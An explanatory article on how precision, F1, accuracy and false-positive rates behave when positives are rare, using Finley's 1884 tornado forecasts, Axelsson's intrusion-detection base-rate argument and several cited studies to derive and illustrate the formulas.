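# Evaluating classifiers for rare events: how precision, F1, specificity and false-positive rates change as negatives grow

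## What do precision, recall, specificity and F1 measure?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as emails that are spam and emails that aren't, or mammograms that show a cancer and mammograms that don't. A classifier built to find something uncommon is usually called a *detector*. A case that has the property the detector looks for is a *positive*, a case that lacks it is a *negative*, and a case that the detector flags, rightly or wrongly, is an *alert*. Testers evaluate a detector by running it on cases whose true class they already know and counting its correct and incorrect classifications. Several measures summarize these counts as a single number, and for rare events they can give very different pictures of the same detector. For example, a detector can classify 99% of all cases correctly even though most of its alerts are wrong.

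Suppose a tester collects 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the detector flags 90 of the positives and 1 of the negatives. Each case is then a true positive, a false negative, a false positive or a true negative.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| **Negative** | 1 false positive (FP) | 99 true negatives (TN) | 100 |
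| **Total** | 91 | 109 | 200 |

The second word of each cell's name is the detector's output, and the first word shows whether that output was right. A false negative is therefore a positive that the detector missed. All the basic metrics are ratios computed from these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Value here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (R) | TP / (TP + FN) | 90/100 = 0.900 | sensitivity, true-positive rate, probability of detection |
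| False-positive rate (f) | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/100 = 0.010 | probability of false detection |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | 99/100 = 0.990 | true-negative rate |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90/91 = 0.989 | positive predictive value |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99/109 = 0.908 | |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 180/191 = 0.942 | Dice coefficient |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 189/200 = 0.945 | proportion correct |

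Specificity and the false-positive rate carry the same information, since each is 1 minus the other.

Recall, specificity and the false-positive rate are shares of an actual class, so each can be calculated from a single row of the first table. Precision is a share of the alerts, so it has to be calculated from a column. Recall is the probability of an alert given a positive, and precision is the probability of a positive given an alert. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) describes the class-wise rates as conditional on the actual class and the predictive values as conditional on the predicted class.

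Recall and precision have the same numerator here, the 90 true positives. Recall's denominator contains only positives, but precision's contains 90 positives and 1 negative, so precision depends on how many of each class the tester collected. If the tester had collected more negatives, the same detector would have produced more false positives and lower precision. Baygin and colleagues compute 22 metrics from a table like this, and 11 of them change when only the mix of classes changes.

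F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of the two. If 1% of cases are positive, a detector that flags every case has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of the two is 0.505, but F1 is about 0.02. The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class is called positive, and it means little if that class isn't named. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 1,000 cases: 40 true positives, 10 false negatives, 20 false positives and 930 true negatives. F1 is 0.727, but it rises to 0.984 if the common class is treated as positive instead.

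### Scores, thresholds and operating points

Most detectors compute a *score* and raise an alert when it reaches a chosen *threshold*. Salmon (2026), in *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall*, uses the example of COVID-19 antibody tests, where the laboratory measures a person's antibody level and declares them infected if it is at or above a cut-off t. Salmon also writes this rule as a statistical hypothesis test in which "healthy" is the default assumption, so a false positive is a Type I error and a false negative is a Type II error. Lowering t catches more infections but also flags more healthy people.

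A detector's recall and false-positive rate both depend on its threshold, and their values at a given threshold are its *operating point*. The detector in the small table has the operating point R = 0.90, f = 0.01. The operating point varied widely in a simulation by Baygin and colleagues, who applied five thresholds, all chosen on separate data, to one set of scores for 2,000 cases, a tenth of them positive. At a threshold of 0.568, recall was 0.780, the false-positive rate 0.037 and precision 0.700. Lowering the threshold to 0.280 raised recall to 0.950 and the false-positive rate to 0.193, but reduced precision to 0.353. Quoting a precision of 0.700 with a recall of 0.950 would be misleading, because neither threshold gives both.

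### Prevalence and the imbalance ratio

*Prevalence*, written π, is the share of all cases that are positive. Another name for it is the base rate. It is often handier to count negatives per positive, which is the *imbalance ratio* k:

k = (1 − π)/π, and in the other direction π = 1/(1 + k).

The odds against a randomly drawn case being positive are k to 1. A balanced set has prevalence π = 0.5 and k = 1. At a prevalence of 10%, k = 9; at 1%, k = 99; and at 0.1%, k = 999.

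The prevalence in a test set usually depends on how somebody happened to assemble the data, and it can differ from the prevalence where people will use the detector. Salmon's antibody data contain 536 samples from people with laboratory-confirmed infections and 976 pre-pandemic samples, which serve as known negatives. The share of positives is therefore 35.5%, or k ≈ 1.8 negatives per positive. Salmon warns that this share may not match the prevalence in any population where a doctor would use the test. Precision depends on this share, while recall and specificity do not.

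### Finley's tornadoes

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor metric for rare events, though most people try it first. Meteorologists debated this in 1884, and *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) is the standard account. From March to May of that year, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made forecasts twice a day for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, classing conditions as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. A "favourable" forecast counted as correct if somebody reported a funnel cloud whose path lay inside the district during the forecast period, usually eight hours. Finley published his percentages of correct forecasts, which exceeded 95% overall.

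Finley printed his results by month and not as a two-by-two table. Murphy pooled them, and the monthly counts of forecasts and successes do add up to the figures that textbooks repeat:

| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado** | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| **No tornado** | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| **Total** | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after his paper came out, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% accurate. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes an anonymous letter to *Science* from that August, saying that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average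 95%.

| Metric | Finley | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Recall | 0.549 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0.026 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.280 | undefined (no alerts) |
| Negative predictive value | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| F1 | 0.371 | 0 |

Accuracy equals πR + (1 − π)(1 − f), an average of recall (R) and specificity (1 − f) weighted by the shares of positives (π) and negatives (1 − π). Tornadoes made up 1.8% of Finley's cases (k ≈ 54), so his recall had a weight of 1.8% in his accuracy and his specificity 98.2%. At the same specificity, catching every tornado instead of none would have raised his accuracy by less than two percentage points.

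Issuing tornado alerts gives higher accuracy than never forecasting a tornado only if more than half of the alerts are correct, that is, if precision exceeds 0.5. Each correct alert adds one right answer to the total for never forecasting a tornado, and each false alarm removes one. Finley's 28 hits and 72 false alarms therefore left him 44 right answers short of that total. Even a forecaster who caught all 51 tornadoes but raised 76 false alarms would have had an accuracy of 97.3%, which is still lower than that of never forecasting a tornado. Ranking forecasters by accuracy would be reasonable if a missed tornado and a needless warning were equally harmful, but hardly anyone believes they are.

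The same thing happens in an example constructed by Baygin and colleagues, with 10,000 cases of which 100 are positive. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives, with 495 false positives, has an accuracy of 0.949, which is lower than the 0.990 of a rule that never flags anything.

Finley's forecasts were still much better than chance. If he had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have been correct, because 1.8% of the cases were tornadoes. He got 28 right, which Ebert and Milne put at a little over 15 times the number expected by chance. His precision of 0.28 is far below the 0.989 in the small balanced table, but random forecasts would have had a precision of about 0.5 there and only 0.018 here. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prevalence.

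Gilbert and others soon proposed better scores, and the dispute over those scores was about the difference between rows and columns. Ebert and Milne recount that when the mathematician M. H. Doolittle multiplied two measures together, Henry Farquhar objected that one tested occurrences for successful prediction and the other tested predictions for fulfilment. Farquhar thought either was fine alone. Recall (28 of 51 tornadoes) is the first kind of measure, and precision (28 of 100 forecasts) is the second.

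Two features of Finley's data apply to detectors generally. First, the table is only as accurate as the record of what happened. Finley wrote that his 800-odd reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Second, the number of negatives depends on what the tester counts as a case. Finley had 2,752 because he scored each district and each period separately, and smaller districts would have produced many more. Murphy reports that a critic named Curtis thought fixed districts were the wrong unit and wanted a single movable area for each day's forecast. That scheme would have removed most of the easy negatives, which account for most of Finley's 96.6% accuracy.

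### Two meanings of "false-positive rate"

The false-positive rate f is the share of *negatives* that the detector flags. Some writers use the same term for the share of *alerts* that are false, which is 1 − precision, and confusing the two can cause serious errors.

Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, uses "false positive rate" to mean the probability that there is no real effect, given a statistically significant result. If 100 of 1,000 tested hypotheses are true, the significance level is 0.05, and the tests detect 80% of real effects, then the tests find 80 real effects and also flag 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. The false-positive rate as defined in the tables above is 45/900, or 5%, while the rate by Machete's definition is 45/125, or 36%.

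Weather forecasters have the same trouble with "false alarm rate". EUMeTrain's training page *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* defines it with the number of non-events as the denominator, which makes it f. But *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service, gave the national "false alarm rate" for 2003 as 0.76, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. A correction, *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), changed the term to "false alarm ratio". It also reported that 10 of the 26 articles that used these terms in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions, and it advised stating the calculation every time.

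"Hit rate" is also ambiguous. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, uses it for recall, which was 0.55 for Finley's forecasts. Ebert and Milne list it as a name for accuracy, which was 0.966 for Finley's forecasts, but use it for recall a couple of pages later.

The mix-up can go unnoticed on a balanced test set. In the first table, the detector flags 1.0% of the negatives, and 1.1% of its alerts are false. For Finley's tornado forecasts, these figures are 2.6% and 72%.

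## What happens to each metric when negatives are added?

The detector from the balanced table flagged 90 of 100 positives and 1 of 100 negatives. Suppose the tester keeps the same positives and threshold but collects more negatives of the same kind, first a thousand, then ten thousand, then a million. Recall stays at 0.90 because the positives haven't changed. The false-positive rate stays at about 0.01 because the detector still flags about one negative in a hundred. Precision and F1 fall, and with a million negatives both are below 2%.

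### Precision and F1 in terms of R, f and k

If there are P positives, there are kP negatives. The detector then produces RP true positives, (1 − R)P false negatives and kfP false positives. When these counts go into the definitions of precision and F1, P cancels:

precision = R/(R + k·f)

F1 = 2R/(R + 1 + k·f)

The number of negatives matters only through k·f, the number of false positives per actual positive. The same substitution gives accuracy = (R + k(1 − f))/(1 + k) and negative predictive value = k(1 − f)/(k(1 − f) + 1 − R).

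The table shows the results of these formulas for the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01. Every row has the same 100 positives, a recall of 0.900 and a specificity of 0.990.

| Negatives | k | False positives | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never raising an alert | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.9450 | 0.5000 | 0.908 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.9818 | 0.9091 | 0.990 |
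| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.474 | 0.621 | 0.9891 | 0.9901 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.151 | 0.9899 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.9900 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

Precision falls to 0.5 at 9,000 negatives, where the detector raises 90 false alerts and 90 correct ones. In general, precision is 0.5 when k = R/f. Beyond that point, never raising an alert is more accurate than using the detector, for the same reason that Finley would have been more accurate if he had never forecast a tornado.

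Accuracy rises in every row while precision falls sharply. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, and as k grows nearly all the weight moves to specificity. Nikolopoulos (2025) describes this limit in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* and notes that accuracy then no longer reflects the ability to detect the event. Accuracy rises here only because the detector's specificity (0.99) is higher than its recall (0.90). If recall had been 0.999, adding negatives would have lowered accuracy slightly. Negative predictive value tends to 1 for almost any detector, including one that flags cases at random, because nearly every unflagged case is a negative once negatives far outnumber positives.

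When k·f is much larger than R, precision is approximately R/(k·f), a limit that *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also derives. Multiplying the number of negatives by ten then cuts precision to about a tenth. The approximation is poor until false positives greatly outnumber true positives. At k = 100 it gives 0.90 when the true figure is 0.474, but at k = 1,000 it gives 0.090 against 0.083. In the same limit, F1 is approximately twice precision, because the harmonic mean of two numbers is nearly twice the smaller one when the other is much larger. Precision has halved by k = 90, but F1 doesn't halve until k·f = 1 + R, which is k = 190 for this detector.

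Published results fit the formulas well. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) tests a neural network that detects early faults in simulated jet engines. In the first of its four data sets, 0.8% of the time windows are anomalous (k ≈ 124), recall is 0.981 and the false-positive rate is 0.034. The formulas give a precision of 0.189 and an F1 of 0.317, compared with the reported 0.196 and 0.327. Rounding in the 0.8% could explain the gap. For the other three data sets, the formulas come within 0.02 of the reported precision and F1. According to the paper, extreme imbalance "deflates the apparent" F1, since the detector catches 98% of anomalies and gives false alarms in only 3.4% of healthy windows. That seems generous, because four out of five alerts are false and a maintenance crew would have to deal with them.

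Gray, Bowes and colleagues make the same point in *Further Thoughts on Precision* about software that predicts which program modules contain defects. A hypothetical detector that catches every defect at a false-positive rate of 0.01 has a precision of 0.99 on a balanced set and 0.50 when 1% of modules are defective. On a NASA data set with 23 defective modules out of 5,589, its precision would be 0.29, or 0.08 if the false-positive rate were 0.05. On the same data, a 2007 paper by Menzies and colleagues had reported a detector with a recall of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 0.14. Its precision was 2%, since only about 17 of the roughly 796 modules it flagged were defective. Gray and colleagues add that flagging the 796 longest modules would have done as well.

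### Why added negatives never raise precision

The formulas assume that f is constant, but even if f changes, adding negatives cannot raise precision or F1 as long as the positives and the threshold stay fixed. TP and FN count only positives, so they don't change. Each added negative raises FP by one if it scores at or above the threshold, and otherwise leaves FP unchanged. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so any increase in FP lowers both, provided TP is greater than zero.

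The false-positive rate comes with no such guarantee. It is an average over the negatives, so each new negative that the detector leaves alone pulls it down and each one that the detector flags pushes it up. Suppose the tester adds 900 negatives to the original 100. What happens to f depends on what they are like:

| The 900 new negatives | False positives in total | f | Specificity | Precision |
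|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy: the detector flags none | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Like the old ones: it flags 1% | 10 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| Hard: they resemble positives and it flags 10% | 91 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.497 |

In the first row, f falls to a tenth of its old value, so a tester who reported only specificity would see an improvement even though precision hasn't improved. The product k·f is FP divided by the number of positives, so adding negatives can't lower it, even when f falls.

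The middle row shows the average case. If the new negatives come from the same mix as the old ones, the detector flags each with probability f, and the expected number of false positives among the 900 is 9. The actual number would typically be between 6 and 12, which gives a measured false-positive rate of 0.007 to 0.013 and a precision of 0.93 to 0.87. Specificity is therefore independent of prevalence only in expectation, and only if the kind of negatives stays the same.

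The proof also assumes that the score of one case doesn't depend on the others. In systems that rank a batch of cases and flag the top 100, new negatives can push positives out of the top 100, which lowers recall as well as precision.

Kurczab and Bojarski (2017), in *The influence of the negative-positive ratio and screening database size*, measured the effect of adding negatives using real data. They trained classifiers to pick out molecules that act on a given protein, then tested them on libraries of 5,000 to 400,000 molecules. For each of eight proteins, every library contained the same active molecules, and the rest were chosen at random from a public database. One of the proteins, a serotonin receptor, had 903 active molecules, so k went from about 5 to about 440. Recall was almost identical in every library, while precision fell as the library grew. For two of the proteins, some algorithms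 lost less precision, as the formula would predict if their false-positive rates were very low. The random molecules were only assumed to be inactive, so any active ones that the classifiers picked out would have counted as false positives, making precision look a little worse than it was.

Removing positives also raises k. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, Siblini et al. (2019) illustrate this by dropping a random half of the positives from a set, which lowers precision but leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged.

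Precision can fall a long way without extreme imbalance if f is large. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a program that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and labels them as economic announcements. They ran it on three lists of candidate dates and checked the results against official calendars. Precision was 1.000 on a list where every date had an announcement, 0.910 where 82% did and 0.183 where 10.5% did. The last list has only about 8.5 negatives per positive, but the program's false-positive rate was 0.361, so there were about three false positives for each real announcement. The formula gives 0.177 for the third list, while averaging the precision on the first two would have predicted 0.955. The formula's accuracy is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues gave it the recall measured on that same third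 list.

### Two detectors can change places

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting precision at a given operating point against prevalence on a logarithmic scale. For its example, with recall R = 0.6 and false-positive rate f = 0.001, the formula gives a precision of 0.99 at a prevalence of 10%, 0.86 at 1%, 0.38 at 0.1% and 0.06 at 0.01%.

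They also show that the F1 ranking of two detectors can flip as prevalence changes. Their example detector and the one in the five-row table illustrate this. On a balanced set, the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 has the higher F1, at 0.942 against 0.750. The two are level at k ≈ 59, and at k = 1,000 the detector with R = 0.6 and f = 0.001 leads by 0.462 to 0.151. F1 depends mostly on recall when negatives are few and mostly on the false-positive rate when there are many. The precision ranking never flips, because precision equals 1/(1 + k·f/R), so the operating point with the higher R/f has the higher precision at every k.

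### How the whole precision-recall curve shifts

A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall as the detector's threshold varies, and a *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, Williams (2021) derives how the precision-recall curve changes with the class ratio r, the number of positives per negative (1/k), by writing precision as R/(R + f/r). R and f are each shares of a single class, so apart from sampling noise they don't change with r, and neither does the ROC curve. At every threshold, the point on the precision-recall curve therefore moves straight down as r shrinks.

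This means that a tester can compute the new curve from the old one without collecting any data. The number of false alerts per correct alert, (1 − precision)/precision, equals k·f/R and so is proportional to k. If precision is p at imbalance ratio k, then at a new ratio k′ it is

p′ = p/(p + (k′/k)(1 − p)).

With ten times as many negatives, a precision of 0.99 becomes 0.91, a precision of 0.90 becomes 0.47 and a precision of 0.50 becomes 0.09. The precision-recall curve therefore stays fairly high at strict thresholds, where precision was nearly perfect, and drops towards the bottom of the plot elsewhere. A point with a measured precision of exactly 1 doesn't move at all, but that can be misleading, because the true false-positive rate may be small rather than zero even when the test set has no false positives at that threshold.

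Williams tested the prediction with a logistic regression classifier on artificial data consisting of two bell-shaped clouds of points. The test set first had 5,000 cases of each class, then 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The precision-recall curve computed from the balanced set agreed well with the one measured on the imbalanced set, and the smaller number of positives accounts for the remaining differences. The result is elementary, but Williams remarks that it doesn't seem to be well known. A widely read 2006 introduction to ROC analysis shows precision-recall curves for r = 1 and r = 0.1 without commenting on how they are related.

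The same substitution gives the general F-score, in which a parameter β sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²)R/(R + k·f + β²).

Setting β = 1 gives the formula for F1. Williams also examines *precision gain*, a rescaled precision that Flach and Kull proposed in 2015, and finds that it simplifies to 1 − f/R. This expression does not depend on the class ratio, so the detector in the five-row table has a precision gain of 0.989 in every row, including the one where 99% of its alerts are false.

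When negatives of the same kind are added, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) stays the same and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) falls. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so AUPRC scores are hard to compare between benchmarks with different prevalences. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) lists anomaly-detection benchmarks in which the share of anomalies ranges from 0.19% to 90%. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.90 on the benchmark with 90% anomalies. F1 has the same problem. A detector that flags half of all cases at random has R = f = 0.5 and so an F1 of 2/(3 + k), which is 0.64 on the benchmark with 90% anomalies and 0.004 on the one with 0.19%.

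### Choosing a new threshold at each k

Raising the threshold as negatives are added lowers the false-positive rate but gives up some recall, and precision can return to its old level or exceed it. Suppose a detector gives high scores to 50 positives and no negatives, and medium scores to the other 50 positives and to 40 of 100 negatives. Flagging both groups gives the best F1, 0.83, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.71. With ten times as many negatives, the medium group contains 400 of them, and flagging only the high scorers gives the best F1. Precision rises to 1, but recall falls to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67.

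Adding negatives can't raise a detector's best attainable F1, even if the threshold is chosen again afterward. At any fixed threshold, adding negatives leaves F1 the same or lowers it. So the F1 at the new best threshold is no higher than it was at that threshold before the addition, which was no higher than the best F1 at the time. The argument holds for any added negatives, but not if the detector is retrained.

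The ROC plot shows why the threshold that maximizes F1 gets stricter as k grows. All operating points with the same F1 lie on a straight line in the plot. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that the lines for every value of F1 meet at a single point outside the plot, where the false-positive rate is −1/k and recall is 0. The highest F1 is on the steepest of these lines that still touches the ROC curve. As k grows, the meeting point moves towards the origin, and the steepest line touches the curve further to the left, where both the false-positive rate and recall are lower.

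How much precision comes back depends on the detector's scores. Assume that the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are 3.61 standard deviations apart. One threshold then gives exactly R = 0.90 and f = 0.01. Re-tuning the threshold for the best F1 at each k gives:

| k | Recall | f | Precision | Best F1 | F1 at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
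| 1 | 0.966 | 0.037 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.942 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.0085 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.742 | 0.0015 | 0.827 | 0.782 | 0.621 |
| 1,000 | 0.546 | 0.00024 | 0.695 | 0.612 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.352 | 0.000033 | 0.513 | 0.418 | 0.018 |

In the last row precision is 0.51 instead of 0.009, but the detector now misses almost two in three positives. The table probably overstates how well real detectors perform, because it relies on the far tail of a bell curve, and real negatives tend to include a few odd cases with very high scores.

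In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) simulated 100,000 cases from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. They reduced the share of positives from 30% to 1%, refitted a logistic regression each time and chose the threshold with the best F1.5, an F-score that favours recall. The best F1.5 fell from 0.794 to 0.344, recall from 0.871 to 0.429 and the false-positive rate from 0.190 to 0.014. At 1% positives, these rates imply a precision of about 0.24, whereas the operating point chosen at 30% would have given about 0.04. When the classes overlap more heavily, the classifier that maximizes F1 finds 45% of positives at a prevalence of 10%, 14% at 1%, 3% at 0.1% and 1% at 0.01%.

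As positives get rarer, the probability threshold that maximizes F1 falls, but a case needs stronger evidence to trigger an alert. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1, so it is never above 0.5. It falls from 0.48 to 0.21 in the table of bell curves, and Holzmann and Klar's probability thresholds fell from 0.250 to 0.099. The evidence needed still increases because low prevalence lowers the cases' probabilities faster than the threshold falls. Holzmann and Klar measure that evidence by how many times more likely the case's features are among positives than among negatives, and the required ratio rose from 0.8 to 10.9.

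Nikolopoulos tested one fixed loan-default model on 42,014 negatives while cutting the number of positives from 2,986 to 42. The F1-optimal threshold ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 and rose as defaults became rarer. It had to rise because the model's probabilities were right for the original prevalence of 6.6% but far too high for a set with 0.1% defaults, so this finding doesn't contradict the result of Lipton and colleagues. With only 42 positives, the best threshold also varied widely from one resample to the next.

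Adding negatives to the training data, rather than the test data, acts much like a change of threshold. Williams argues that for a detector that outputs probabilities, changing the class ratio in training shifts the threshold without changing the curves on the test set. In Kurczab and Bojarski's experiments, more negatives in training lowered recall and raised precision for every algorithm except Naïve Bayes, whose results hardly changed.

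Holzmann and Klar treat the loss of recall as a defect of F-scores, because tuning for them eventually produces a detector that ignores the rare class. Nikolopoulos agrees, and both papers propose replacement scores whose best threshold does not grow without limit as positives get rarer. Whether the loss of recall is a defect depends on the costs of errors. If a missed positive and a false alert each have a fixed cost, a detector *should* require stronger evidence to raise an alert as positives get rarer. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but answers that in fields such as bank supervision, the cost of a miss grows as the event gets rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. That may be true of a banking crisis, but it is hard to see why it would be true of a faulty jet engine or a defective software module.

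## How low must the false-positive rate be when events are rare?

At 1,000 negatives per positive, the detector with R = 0.90 and f = 0.01 gives eleven false alerts for each correct one. Someone who is designing or buying a detector usually wants to run that calculation backwards: if the event is this rare and a given share of alerts must be right, what is the largest false-positive rate they can accept? The easiest way to work this out is with odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

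odds that an alert is true = π/(1 − π) × R/f

The first factor, the *prior odds*, equals 1/k and depends only on how rare positives are. The second, the *likelihood ratio* R/f, depends only on the detector and its threshold. For this detector R/f is 90, so at a prevalence of 1% an alert raises the odds that a case is positive from 1:99 to 90:99, which gives a precision of 48%. An independent second check on the alert would multiply the odds again by its own likelihood ratio.

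A target precision p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). Solving for f gives

largest tolerable f = R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p.

With a recall of 0.90, the limits are:

| Prevalence | k | f for 10% precision | f for 50% precision | f for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 8.2% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.81% | 0.090% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.081% | 0.0090% | 0.0010% |

For half of the alerts to be true at 90% recall, the false-positive rate f must be slightly lower than the prevalence. Requiring 90% precision divides this limit by 9, and requiring 99% divides it by 99. Perfect recall would raise these limits by only a ninth.

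### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful such software can be. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The "base-rate fallacy" means ignoring the prior odds. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill.

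Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day (log entries of what users and programs do). The site suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, an estimate that came from an earlier study of attacks on one kind of Unix system. Twenty records in a million are therefore positive, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. To count alarms, Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, two of which are intrusions, so the prevalence is the same. The middle row of this table applies the same formula to a rate in between the ones that Axelsson discusses:

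| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if R = 1 | Precision if R = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate f has to be below 1 in 100,000 events, and that testers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to catch, which amounts to looking at k·f instead of f.

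In published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct. A few came close to the required rate, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation was too easy, because the organizers changed the attacks between training and testing but seemingly not the ordinary traffic.

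### Do people ignore alarms that are mostly false?

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on a claim about how people respond to false alarms. In the middle row of the table, the site's security officer gets about a dozen alarms a day, one or two of them real. One person could probably check them all, but Axelsson believed the officer would learn to ignore them. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false, but Axelsson noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

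Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how the false alarm rate affects the people who review alarms, using 51 volunteers from a university. Each volunteer judged 50 simulated alarms about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. One group saw alarms of which 50% were false, and the other saw alarms of which 86% were false. The 86% group took 40% longer, and the median precision of the alarms they passed on to a senior analyst was 0.33, against 0.80 in the 50% group. Median recall was about the same (0.86 in the 86% group and 0.83 in the 50% group). Mean recall was lower in the 86% group (0.69 against 0.78), but the difference was not statistically significant.

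The second group's precision would have fallen even if it had judged each alarm exactly as the first group did, because it had about six false alarms for every real one. With the same recall and false-positive rate as the first group, the formula predicts a precision of about 0.39. The second group's median was 0.33 and its mean 0.42. Layman and Roden suggest that the group saw too few real alarms to learn what they look like, or that it escalated doubtful ones to be safe, but neither explanation is needed for the fall in precision.

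So these volunteers did not ignore the alarms, although an hour in a computer lab is a weak test of how years of false alarms affect people. The evidence for Axelsson's view is stronger at the extremes. In earlier experiments that Layman and Roden review, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. Another study found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails when these were very rare, but only when 99% of alarms were false.

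Clinics accept precision far below 50% in breast-cancer screening. According to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, they recall 12% of patients after a digital mammogram, and only 4.4% of those recalls end in a cancer diagnosis. Clinics still follow them up, presumably because a missed cancer is so much worse than a second scan. The lowest acceptable precision therefore depends on the burden of checking an alert and the harm from a miss, so there is no good reason to treat 50% as a general minimum.

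### Alerts in a real security centre

Axelsson had to guess how common intrusions are. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted them at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which has a nine-member security team. The network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, about 25,000 a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day.

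| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A *benign trigger* is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an innocent explanation, such as a security centre's own scan for weak spots. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found that security analysts attribute most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

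Precision here is about one in 13,000 if only successful attacks count as positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Axelsson counted attempts and assumed one or two a day. Attempts were far more common at this centre, where failed ones alone set off about 6,800 alerts a day, but successful attacks were far rarer than Axelsson's assumed rate, with only 11 recorded in roughly four years. Axelsson's guess of 0.7 for a realistic recall holds up better, because the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 attacks.

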